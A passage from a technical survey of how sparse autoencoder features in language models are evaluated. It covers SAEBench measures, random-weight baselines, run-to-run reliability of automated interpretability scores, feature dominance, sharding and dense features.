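Some earlier evaluations used models that play chess or Othello, where the board state provides known concepts. *SAEBench* extends the comparison to language models with the following eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it uses the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to pick out the passages that activate it |
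| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often first-letter features fail and other features take over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge but spares other knowledge |
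| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on, say, gender to identify a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

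For L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, while a design called Matryoshka came fifth of the seven. But in the usual L0 range, about 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries at the same time, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activity without using the rest. This probably makes absorption harder, because a small dictionary that contains "starts with S" but not "short" still has to reconstruct the activity for the word "short".

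The original design with the L1 penalty had the worst reconstruction, but its largest versions, at L0 values above 200, were the best at identifying a concept from a single feature. Larger dictionaries improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. A researcher looking only at reconstruction and description scores would have seen steady improvement with size and missed that features were failing more often to activate where they should.

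*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts serious doubt on two of the measures, SCR and TPP. On artificial data with known concepts, SCR at its standard setting gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and TPP had no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true concepts. On a real model, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer when each test removed 500 features. Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, advises against using either measure.

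That leaves Matryoshka ahead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The sparse probing scores were close together, so absorption and RAVEL are the better evidence. Matryoshka's advantage may also depend on the model, since its lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. The general finding still holds, because the mismatch between reconstruction and absorption doesn't depend on SCR, TPP or Matryoshka. For example, P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs but worse reconstruction.

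### Completeness against monosemanticity

Zhang and Wang reanalysed the scores of 246 *SAEBench* SAEs. They measured completeness by loss recovered and monosemanticity by the automated interpretability score. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the SAEs with about 4,000 features. Scores on unlearning, one of the more practical tasks in the benchmark, also correlated negatively with completeness (−0.56) and positively with monosemanticity (0.49).

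Zhang and Wang interpret this negative correlation as a trade-off in which a small SAE has to give up reconstruction to get interpretable features. But the correlation could also come from differences in L0, which varied enormously across the SAEs. *SAEBench* found that a high L0 improves reconstruction, while a low L0 often helps interpretability. Mixing SAEs with high and low L0 would therefore produce a negative correlation even if better reconstruction did not reduce interpretability at any given L0. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SAEs with the same L0 and size.

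The label "monosemanticity" also overstates what the score measures, since a description that covers two unrelated meanings can still score well. The analysis shows more directly that SAEs with better reconstruction had features that were harder to describe.

### The case for reconstruction scores

A dictionary with poor reconstruction is missing part of what the layer contains, and description scores don't measure this because they only cover features in the dictionary. In the invented example, a dictionary containing only Unit A would have a perfect description score but account for less than 1% of the three units' squared activity (40 out of 5,060). Karvonen and colleagues therefore call good performance on the error–sparsity curve necessary but not sufficient.

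Reconstruction also matters for many of the uses researchers have in mind. Completeness had a rank correlation of 0.97 with RAVEL scores in Zhang and Wang's analysis. They argue that editing features can't change a fact the features never captured. Part of the correlation probably comes from L0 again, since RAVEL scores also rise when more features are active.

Squared error is also unusually steady. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished the versions with any confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. Squared error is therefore useful for detecting small changes in an SAE, but it can still give the wrong dictionary a better score, as it did on the artificial data with an L0 of 5.

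The most direct evidence for the standard scores comes from combining them. Zhang and Wang ranked groups of SAEs by a composite of squared error, sparsity and the share of dead features. They compared this ranking with their own test of monosemanticity, in which a language model uses a feature's description to put three examples in order of activation. The correlation was 0.71 for the quarter of features that carry the largest share of activation, but only 0.36 for all features. Including sparsity may explain why the composite did better than reconstruction alone, which was associated with lower interpretability scores in the other analysis.

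This supports using the composite during training, when testing every feature would be impractical. The composite is much less reliable for choosing the best group, since only one or two of its ten highest-ranked groups were also in the top ten for monosemanticity.

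## Automated scores on untrained models and in repeated runs

Researchers also judge SAEs by having language models describe the SAEs' features and grade the descriptions. Many take a high average grade as evidence that the SAE has found concepts the network learned, and some compare averages across papers to choose between SAE designs. Both uses assume that the grades would be lower if the network had learned nothing and that repeating the evaluation would give the same result, and researchers have started to check these assumptions.

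### From a feature to a score

Automated scoring usually combines a collection of text (the corpus), a sample of passages on which the feature fires, an explainer model and a scorer model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* ran 10,000 passages of 32 tokens through a language model and recorded each feature's activations. The explainer read up to ten passages that activated the feature strongly and described the feature in one or two sentences. The scorer then received the description and some passages, but no activations. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activations. For detection, fuzzing and purity, it makes simpler judgements.

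In detection, the scorer is given ten whole passages that activate the feature strongly and ten random ones that don't, and labels each as fitting the description or not. The score is the AUC, which for yes-or-no answers is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the activating passages and its accuracy on the others. If it correctly labels seven of the ten activating passages and nine of the ten others, the score is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

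Fuzzing tests a feature's description against individual tokens. Each passage has certain tokens marked, either ones on which the feature fires or ones on which it doesn't, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description. If a feature fires on "oven" but its description is "cooking", the scorer could pick out the right passages in a detection test, but in fuzzing it would probably also accept a marked "onion".

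Purity, a metric from *FADE*, measures whether a feature's strong activations belong to the described concept. The scorer rates passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and the researchers discard those rated 1. They rank the rest from strongest to weakest activation. At each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages up to that point that express it, and purity is the average of these shares. For example, if the first, second and fourth of four ranked passages express the concept, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. If the unrelated passage ranks first instead, purity is 0.64.

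All three scores can miss a unit's second meaning. The invented Unit C fires at strength 6 on French words and at strength 4 on chess moves. If each word or move appeared in its own passage, the description "French" would get a purity of 1 because all the French passages rank above the chess ones, while "chess moves" would get only 0.33. Detection and fuzzing would also miss the chess moves if they used only the ten strongest passages.

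### Networks with random weights

A description can be accurate without revealing anything that a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether automated scores reflect learning. It uses SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper compares five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

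| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New noise every time a token occurs | Trained |

For the re-randomised versions, the researchers drew new values with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, to preserve the overall scale of the weights. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

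On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control was near chance, which shows that the scorer wasn't just approving everything. Detection results were similar. Too little training data doesn't explain the overlap, because SAEs trained on a billion tokens gave similar results on two of the models.

The researchers also trained deliberately undersized SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token. These were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their description scores were close to those of the full-sized SAEs.

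### Why random networks produce describable features

A network with random weights has not learned what "Stark" means, but it still processes the token roughly the same way each time. In one fully re-randomised model, Heap and colleagues found a feature in layer 20 that fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In another random model, a feature fires on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A person could describe either feature in a few words.

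The mathematics is simple for a single random matrix W. If a layer's activity is a sum of a few active concepts or tokens,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

then the output of the matrix is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few items are active at the same strengths, so an SAE can look for the new directions. The control removes this regularity by giving a token a different embedding each time it appears.

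Nonlinear layers make the calculation harder, so Heap and colleagues also ran experiments with artificial data. They passed mixtures of sparse signals through a small random MLP and found that SAEs could still reconstruct the output with few active features. Even structureless noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through the MLP. Random layers may therefore preserve the sparsity in the text and also add some apparent sparsity. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

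But even easy features sometimes get poor descriptions. The explainer described the "Stark" feature as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which misses the pattern. Poor descriptions may therefore cause part of the overlap between trained and random networks by lowering the scores of both.

### Separating the networks by token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They took the examples used to write the description, added up the activation on each distinct token and divided by the total to get a share pᵢ. The entropy of these shares is

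H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activation is spread equally over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy distinguished trained networks from random ones, although fuzzing did not. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

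The control had high entropy throughout, but its features fired on many tokens with no describable pattern, so high entropy alone doesn't show abstraction. Plotting entropy against fuzzing scores for individual features in the largest model gives more useful evidence. In random networks, features that fired on more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained network had a group of features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

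This comparison shows that a high average fuzzing score isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found learned concepts. It can't determine whether a particular feature reflects learning, because trained networks also have features that fire on a single token, and later layers may use them.

### The case for the scores

In some settings, the scores separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues report relatively low scores for the random versions of the smallest models, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. They also note that Bricken and colleagues' automated scores had separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

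One possible reason for the narrowing gap is the size of the SAEs. An SAE on the 70-million-parameter model had about 33,000 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. On the largest model it had about 262,000, enough for several per token. But SAE size can't be the whole explanation, because results on the 160-million-parameter model were stable when the researchers varied the SAE's size from about 12,000 to 98,000 features.

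In earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case because a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, so preserving the input already gives features that look meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or match a simple pattern in the input.

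Another defence of SAEs is that the SAE may be working correctly on the random network. The network preserves the identity of tokens, and a feature that fires on "Stark" describes that accurately. I find this defence convincing, and Heap and colleagues say that their results don't show that SAEs fail to capture learned computation. But it doesn't justify inferring learned computation from a high score, which is the inference their experiment tested.

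### Random networks as a statistical baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to their emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance results. In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method produces for a system known to lack the mechanism described.

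The paper proposes running the same method on B randomised copies of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With five, it is 1/6, so even a trained network that beat every copy would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A test with few copies could therefore miss a real difference, so overlapping scores don't prove that there is none.

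The paper demonstrates the test on linear probes rather than SAEs. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT model told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies.

The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A third experiment shows how to separate the information that comes from the embeddings from what the layers learned. Probes predicted the locations of places from Pythia-160M's embeddings with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45. After random layers this fell to about 0.38, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings.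 The difference between the trained and random results is better evidence of learning than the trained result alone.

The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can still fit a trained network equally well. In the paper's example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone leaves the output unchanged, so an explanation that includes only A fits as well as one that includes only B. A random baseline can't replace the kind of experiment that exposes this problem, such as forcing A to 1 when X is 0. The real output then changes to 1, but an explanation containing only B predicts that it will stay 0.

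### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder directions, which determine what each feature responds to. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

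Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features from each SAE with a form of detection that used 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 others. Detection accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that high scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

A soft-frozen direction can still learn a lot, which helps explain the near-tie. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should fire, and detection measures only that.

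The version with a random encoder is therefore the fairer baseline for description scores, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Detection therefore separated learned firing patterns from random ones. The soft-frozen result is better evidence that detection is a poor test of whether the decoder directions are right.

### Repeating the same evaluation

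Even a score that separates trained from random networks is of little use for choosing features if it changes with each run. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The researchers used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They changed one part of the evaluation at a time:

- the corpus (two general text collections, Wikipedia or computer code)
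- the random draw of ten example passages from a feature's top 100
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original or one of three paraphrases)
- the SAE design (standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka)

For the first four, they could score the same features repeatedly and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

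Variance between features reflects stable differences in their scores, while variance within features reflects how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If these variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate at or below zero means that two scores for the same feature were no more alike than scores for different features. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B.

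| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores changed little when descriptions were reworded, so the scores depended mostly on meaning, but they did vary with the choice of example passages. For one feature, three draws of passages led to the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

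A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret because a specialised feature, such as one for comments in computer code, should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, where specialised features are a less likely explanation because both are broad text collections.

### Evaluation choices against SAE design

The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. Corpus, draw, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation than SAE design did, for all four scores on both models. Design accounted for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus-8B, where the paper's table gives 15% and its text 11%.

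This comparison adds up four sources of variation on one side and has only three SAE designs on the other, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The direct comparisons between designs are more informative. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference was on simulation, where standard SAEs scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than Matryoshka SAEs. On fuzzing, the two designs scored almost the same. A researcher who compares designs on one corpus with one draw could easily mistake a difference in the evaluation for a difference between the SAEs. *SAEBench*'s evidence for Matryoshka is less affected by this problem because it came mainly from absorption and RAVEL, which don't depend on written descriptions.

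### Unstable rankings and averages

Unreliable scores matter most when researchers use them to choose individual features to study. On Pythia-160M, two random draws produced lists of the ten highest-scoring features that shared, on average, fewer than one feature when scored by simulation, detection or purity, and about two when scored by fuzzing. When only the wording changed, the detection lists shared about nine.

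The average scores were often much steadier than the rankings. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, and average detection and fuzzing scores barely changed across draws. Someone who looked only at these averages would not have known that the rankings were changing.

Average simulation scores varied widely between draws. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. Average purity also varied, from about 0.3 to 0.6. If the draws differed only in which passages were randomly picked for each feature, averages over 150 or more features should agree to within a few hundredths. Instead, the scores seem to have shifted together, in almost the same way on both models. Something common to all the features in a draw, such as an evaluation setting, is a more likely cause than chance.

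This shift lowers the ICC for draws because the ICC counts it as variation within features. Correcting for the shift with the published averages and standard deviations gives an ICC of roughly 0 to 0.12 for simulation and purity, which is still very poor. The changing top-ten lists also point to poor reliability, since adding the same amount to every score would not change them.

Some of the unreliability also comes from how this study implemented the scores. With ten activating and ten other passages, one changed answer moves a detection score by 0.05. Across draws, the standard deviation between features was only about 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer could move a feature far up or down the ranking. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt it prints, the model is told to give one number per passage, which leaves far less data for the correlation.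 Average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance, so they provided little basis for ranking features. Larger tests could be more reliable.

### Validity and reliability

Studies of repeated runs test whether a score is reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives a similar result. Studies of random networks test whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what researchers use it to measure. Fuzzing could give the "Stark" feature the same high score every time and still be invalid as evidence of learning. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests only reliability, so its results don't show that the features themselves are unstable or hard to interpret.

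Poor reliability limits how valid a single score can be. As a rule, the correlation between a score and any fixed property of the features can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Detection had a reliability (ICC) of 0.18 across draws on Pythia-160M, which puts the limit at about 0.42. Even if detection measured interpretability perfectly on average, one run would be a poor guide to which features are most interpretable.

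Averages over many features can be reliable despite this problem, because independent errors partly cancel. Noise in individual scores therefore doesn't by itself invalidate Heap and colleagues' comparison of whole networks, provided that every network gets the same evaluation. For individual features, averaging over repeated draws reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, averaging k draws raises a reliability of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Detection on Pythia-160M would then need about 14 draws per feature to reach an ICC of 0.75.

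## SAE features that carry most of the activation

Averaging over many features makes a score steadier, but the meaning of the average depends on which part of each feature's activation range the test covers and whether every feature counts equally. Papers often leave these choices unstated.

A metric's formula can set the range of activations it scores. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes a score for image features that measures how much the images that activate a feature also share other active features. An image counts only if the feature's activation exceeds its average over the training data. If a feature fires at strength 5 on 1% of images, that average is 0.05, so every image on which it fires counts. If a feature fires on every image, at strengths spread evenly between 4 and 6, the average is 5, so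 only the half with stronger activations counts.

### Dominance

Most published averages give every feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that features with a larger share of the activation should count for more, because misreading one of them distorts more of what the SAE represents. They call this share dominance:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + |f₃(x)| + …)

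Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on token x. A feature's mean dominance is the average of ρᵢ(x) over all tokens.

Suppose ten features are active on a token, one at strength 11 and nine at strength 1. The total is 20, so the strong feature has a dominance of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. Suppose also that these shares hold on average across tokens, and that the strong feature's description scores 0.2 while each of the others scores 0.9. The plain average is 0.83, even though the feature with more than half of the activation has a bad description. Weighting by dominance gives 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

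Real dictionaries are less extreme, but their activation is still spread very unevenly across features. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, ten would supply 0.24% if all features contributed equally. In some SAEs, the top ten supplied over 30%.

Activation was often spread less evenly across features in sparser SAEs, which Zhang and Wang find counterintuitive. This is partly arithmetic, because a feature that fires on every token at a typical strength supplies 5% of the activation when 20 features are active, but only 0.5% when 200 are. In one set of TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between sparsity and unevenness was close to zero.

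### Ranking three passages by activation

Zhang and Wang evaluated over 600 SAEs to test whether dominant features are harder to interpret. They sampled more than 28,000 features, taking 20 from each quarter of an SAE's dominance ranking. A language model, Mistral-7B, was given the 20 passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a one-sentence description of the feature. The same model then used the description to rank three new passages by activation, one low, one medium and one high. The score is the share of 20 such rankings that were entirely correct. Random guessing would score about 17%.

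The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, a small gap of less than half a question per feature. The dominant features scored lower in 65% of SAEs, which is too many to attribute to chance, but they scored the same or higher in the others. Even if the top quarter supplied 90% of the activation, weighting the two scores accordingly would lower the overall average only from 63.5% to 62.0%.

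The gap also depended on the SAE design. The table gives the differences in percentage points and the median number of features active on a token.

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| Standard | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
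| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

The differences for JumpReLU and Gated were not significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that these SAEs were not sparse enough, because no feature can supply much of the activation when hundreds of others are active. Their experiments on artificial data with controlled sparsity support this for JumpReLU, since all 15 SAEs showed a significant gap, but offer little support for Gated, since only three of 15 did. The gap also varied by base model and was largest on Pythia-160M, at 6.3 points. On GPT-2 Small, it was 1.4 points in a public set of SAEs, but it reversed in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained, where dominant features scored 2.7 points higher.

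The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that fire about as often. It was 2.1 points, against 1.6 without matching. Dominant features tend to fire more often, which could make their questions harder. The high and medium passages both come from the stronger half of a feature's range, and if a feature fires very often, they may be almost equally strong. Longer descriptions didn't close the gap either. On six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which language models wrote and judged the descriptions.

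The results on artificial data are more mixed because they depend on the score. In 71 of 105 SAEs, the best-matching concept stood out from the second-best significantly less for dominant features than for the rest, which suggests that dominant features mix concepts. But dominant features also had a higher average correlation with their best-matching concept (0.45, against 0.27 for the rest), so a researcher who looked only at that score would have called them more interpretable. Their correlation with the presence of either of two concepts was higher still, at 0.62, which also suggests mixing.

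### What binary scores miss

Zhang and Wang also tested the ranking method on 80 invented features with known rules. Each feature fires strongly in one kind of scene, moderately in another and not at all in a third. They wrote a correct description of each feature, and a wrong one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activations on a fixed scale, as simulation does, scored it higher for 67. Binary methods, which check only whether the feature fires, did so for at most 22.

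The binary methods had little chance of telling the two descriptions apart, because both give the same account of when the feature fires. The experiment shows that such methods miss errors about how strongly a feature fires, but it can't show how often descriptions of real features contain these errors.

A comparison on real features is more informative. Zhang and Wang took two SAEs whose dominant features had scored 11.8 and 9.5 points below the rest on the ranking test, and gave the same features a binary test. The dominant features scored level with the rest on the binary test. The descriptions of dominant features apparently predicted when those features fire about as well as other descriptions did, but were worse at predicting how strongly. This falls short of evidence that the features are polysemantic, because a feature can respond to a single concept with strengths that one short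 sentence doesn't capture.

### Two features with one direction

Dominant features are also more likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

The training objective doesn't directly discourage an SAE from splitting one concept across several features. For example, an SAE could have one feature for the colour of clothes and another for the colour of everything else, both with the same decoder direction. Only one would fire on any token, so reconstruction and L0 would be as good as with a single colour feature. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

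The main example comes from an SAE on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only seven times. The researchers then added each decoder direction, at equal strength, to 18 prompts at positions where neither feature was active. Both usually raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim", and their overall effects on the output were very similar, with a cosine of 0.94.

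Each of these features has a simple, accurate description of its input, so neither would score poorly on a description metric. But someone who wants to know what raises the score of "aim" and finds only one of them would get an incomplete answer. Sharding can also make each feature less dominant, because a direction that supplies 10% of the activation through one feature may supply 5% through each of two.

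Most redundant pairs don't look like this worked example. The two features fired at largely separate positions in only 21.5% of pairs. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption.

### The case for testing strong activations

The ranking test penalises a description that can't explain differences in strength, but there is a reasonable argument for looking only at strong activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward interpretations, based on how well the text fitted the interpretation.

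Strong activations fitted a feature's interpretation very well, and weaker ones fitted it less well. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, almost all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence, or that the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. They also suggest that the SAE may separate features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the interpretation may be slightly wrong.

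Some researchers are not very concerned about the weakest activations, because setting them to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error, and because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. The second reason is plausible for a single token, since a feature's contribution to the layer grows in proportion to its activation. But weak activations may still matter together, since 25 activations of 2 contribute as much squared activity as one activation of 10.

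### Neurons described over their whole range

To test the weaker activations of neurons in an image classifier, La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found the best description for each. An earlier study had judged 31% of neurons polysemantic based on their strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the descriptions for all five ranges were related. By that standard, about 85% were polysemantic. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths.

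The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because checking five ranges gives five chances to find something unrelated. If each range independently had a 31% chance of failing, 84% of neurons would fail in at least one. The researchers also acknowledge that the judgements were subjective.

Their results partly support ignoring the weakest activations. For 93% of neurons, the lowest activation range matched only vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. However, masking that range changed 9.7% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four ranges. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. A strong activation therefore affects predictions far more than a weak one, but there are so many weak ones that their combined effect is similar.

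Which range of activations to test depends on how people will use the feature. Someone who uses it as a detector can set a high threshold, so only the strong activations need to fit the description. A claim about everything the feature does in the network must be tested on the whole range.

### Features that fire on many tokens

A feature can also supply a lot of activation by firing often. Researchers have suspected that such features are side effects of SAE training, partly because their activations are hard to interpret. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using features they call dense, which fire on more than 10% of tokens.

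Researchers took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the layer's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the layer. Many dense features also came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so representing a quantity that takes both signs requires two features.

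Sun and colleagues identified roles for many of them. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others relate to parts of speech, or promote words that begin with a particular letter. These roles are intelligible, but a list of a feature's strongest words may not reveal them. Zhang and Wang's test used passages of only 16 tokens, which are usually too short to show a position within a paragraph. If their dominant features included many like these, part of the gap could come from the test. Matching features by how often they fire would not rule this out, because features that fire equally often can have different roles.

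Another group of features is harder to describe because their meaning seems to change with the text. One pair of opposite features separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one side of such a pair and asked a language model judge which side the new text matched. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

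Sun and colleagues suggest that these features track whichever topic is active, although they can't rule out a general meaning that people haven't recognised. If the features do track the active topic, a fixed description would make each one look polysemantic even though it has a single function.

### Size and importance

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as "those contributing most to model computation", but their formula measures only the size of a feature's activations. A feature that fired at 11 on every token would be highly dominant, yet it would carry no information about the text, and the SAE could replace it with a constant. Activation size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving a feature's activations and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the feature's dominance. Templeton and colleagues avoid this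 scaling problem by multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction.

Some dense features can be large but have little direct effect on a model's output. The last step of a language model turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Certain directions in the stream barely affect these scores, even though they account for a substantial part of its total size. In layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found that only 0.4% of SAE features lined up with these directions, but three-quarters of those were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all the dense features.

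Such features can still influence the output indirectly, because the model divides the residual stream by its size before the last step. Suppose the part the last step uses has length 3 and the part it ignores, at right angles, has length 4. The total length is 5, so division shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the ignored part, the useful part would be 1 after division, so the differences between token scores would be larger and the model would be more confident. Sun and colleagues observed this effect when they removed the direction of one pair of features, and the effect was much weaker when they held the divisor fixed. Removing some other features of this kind had almost no effect.

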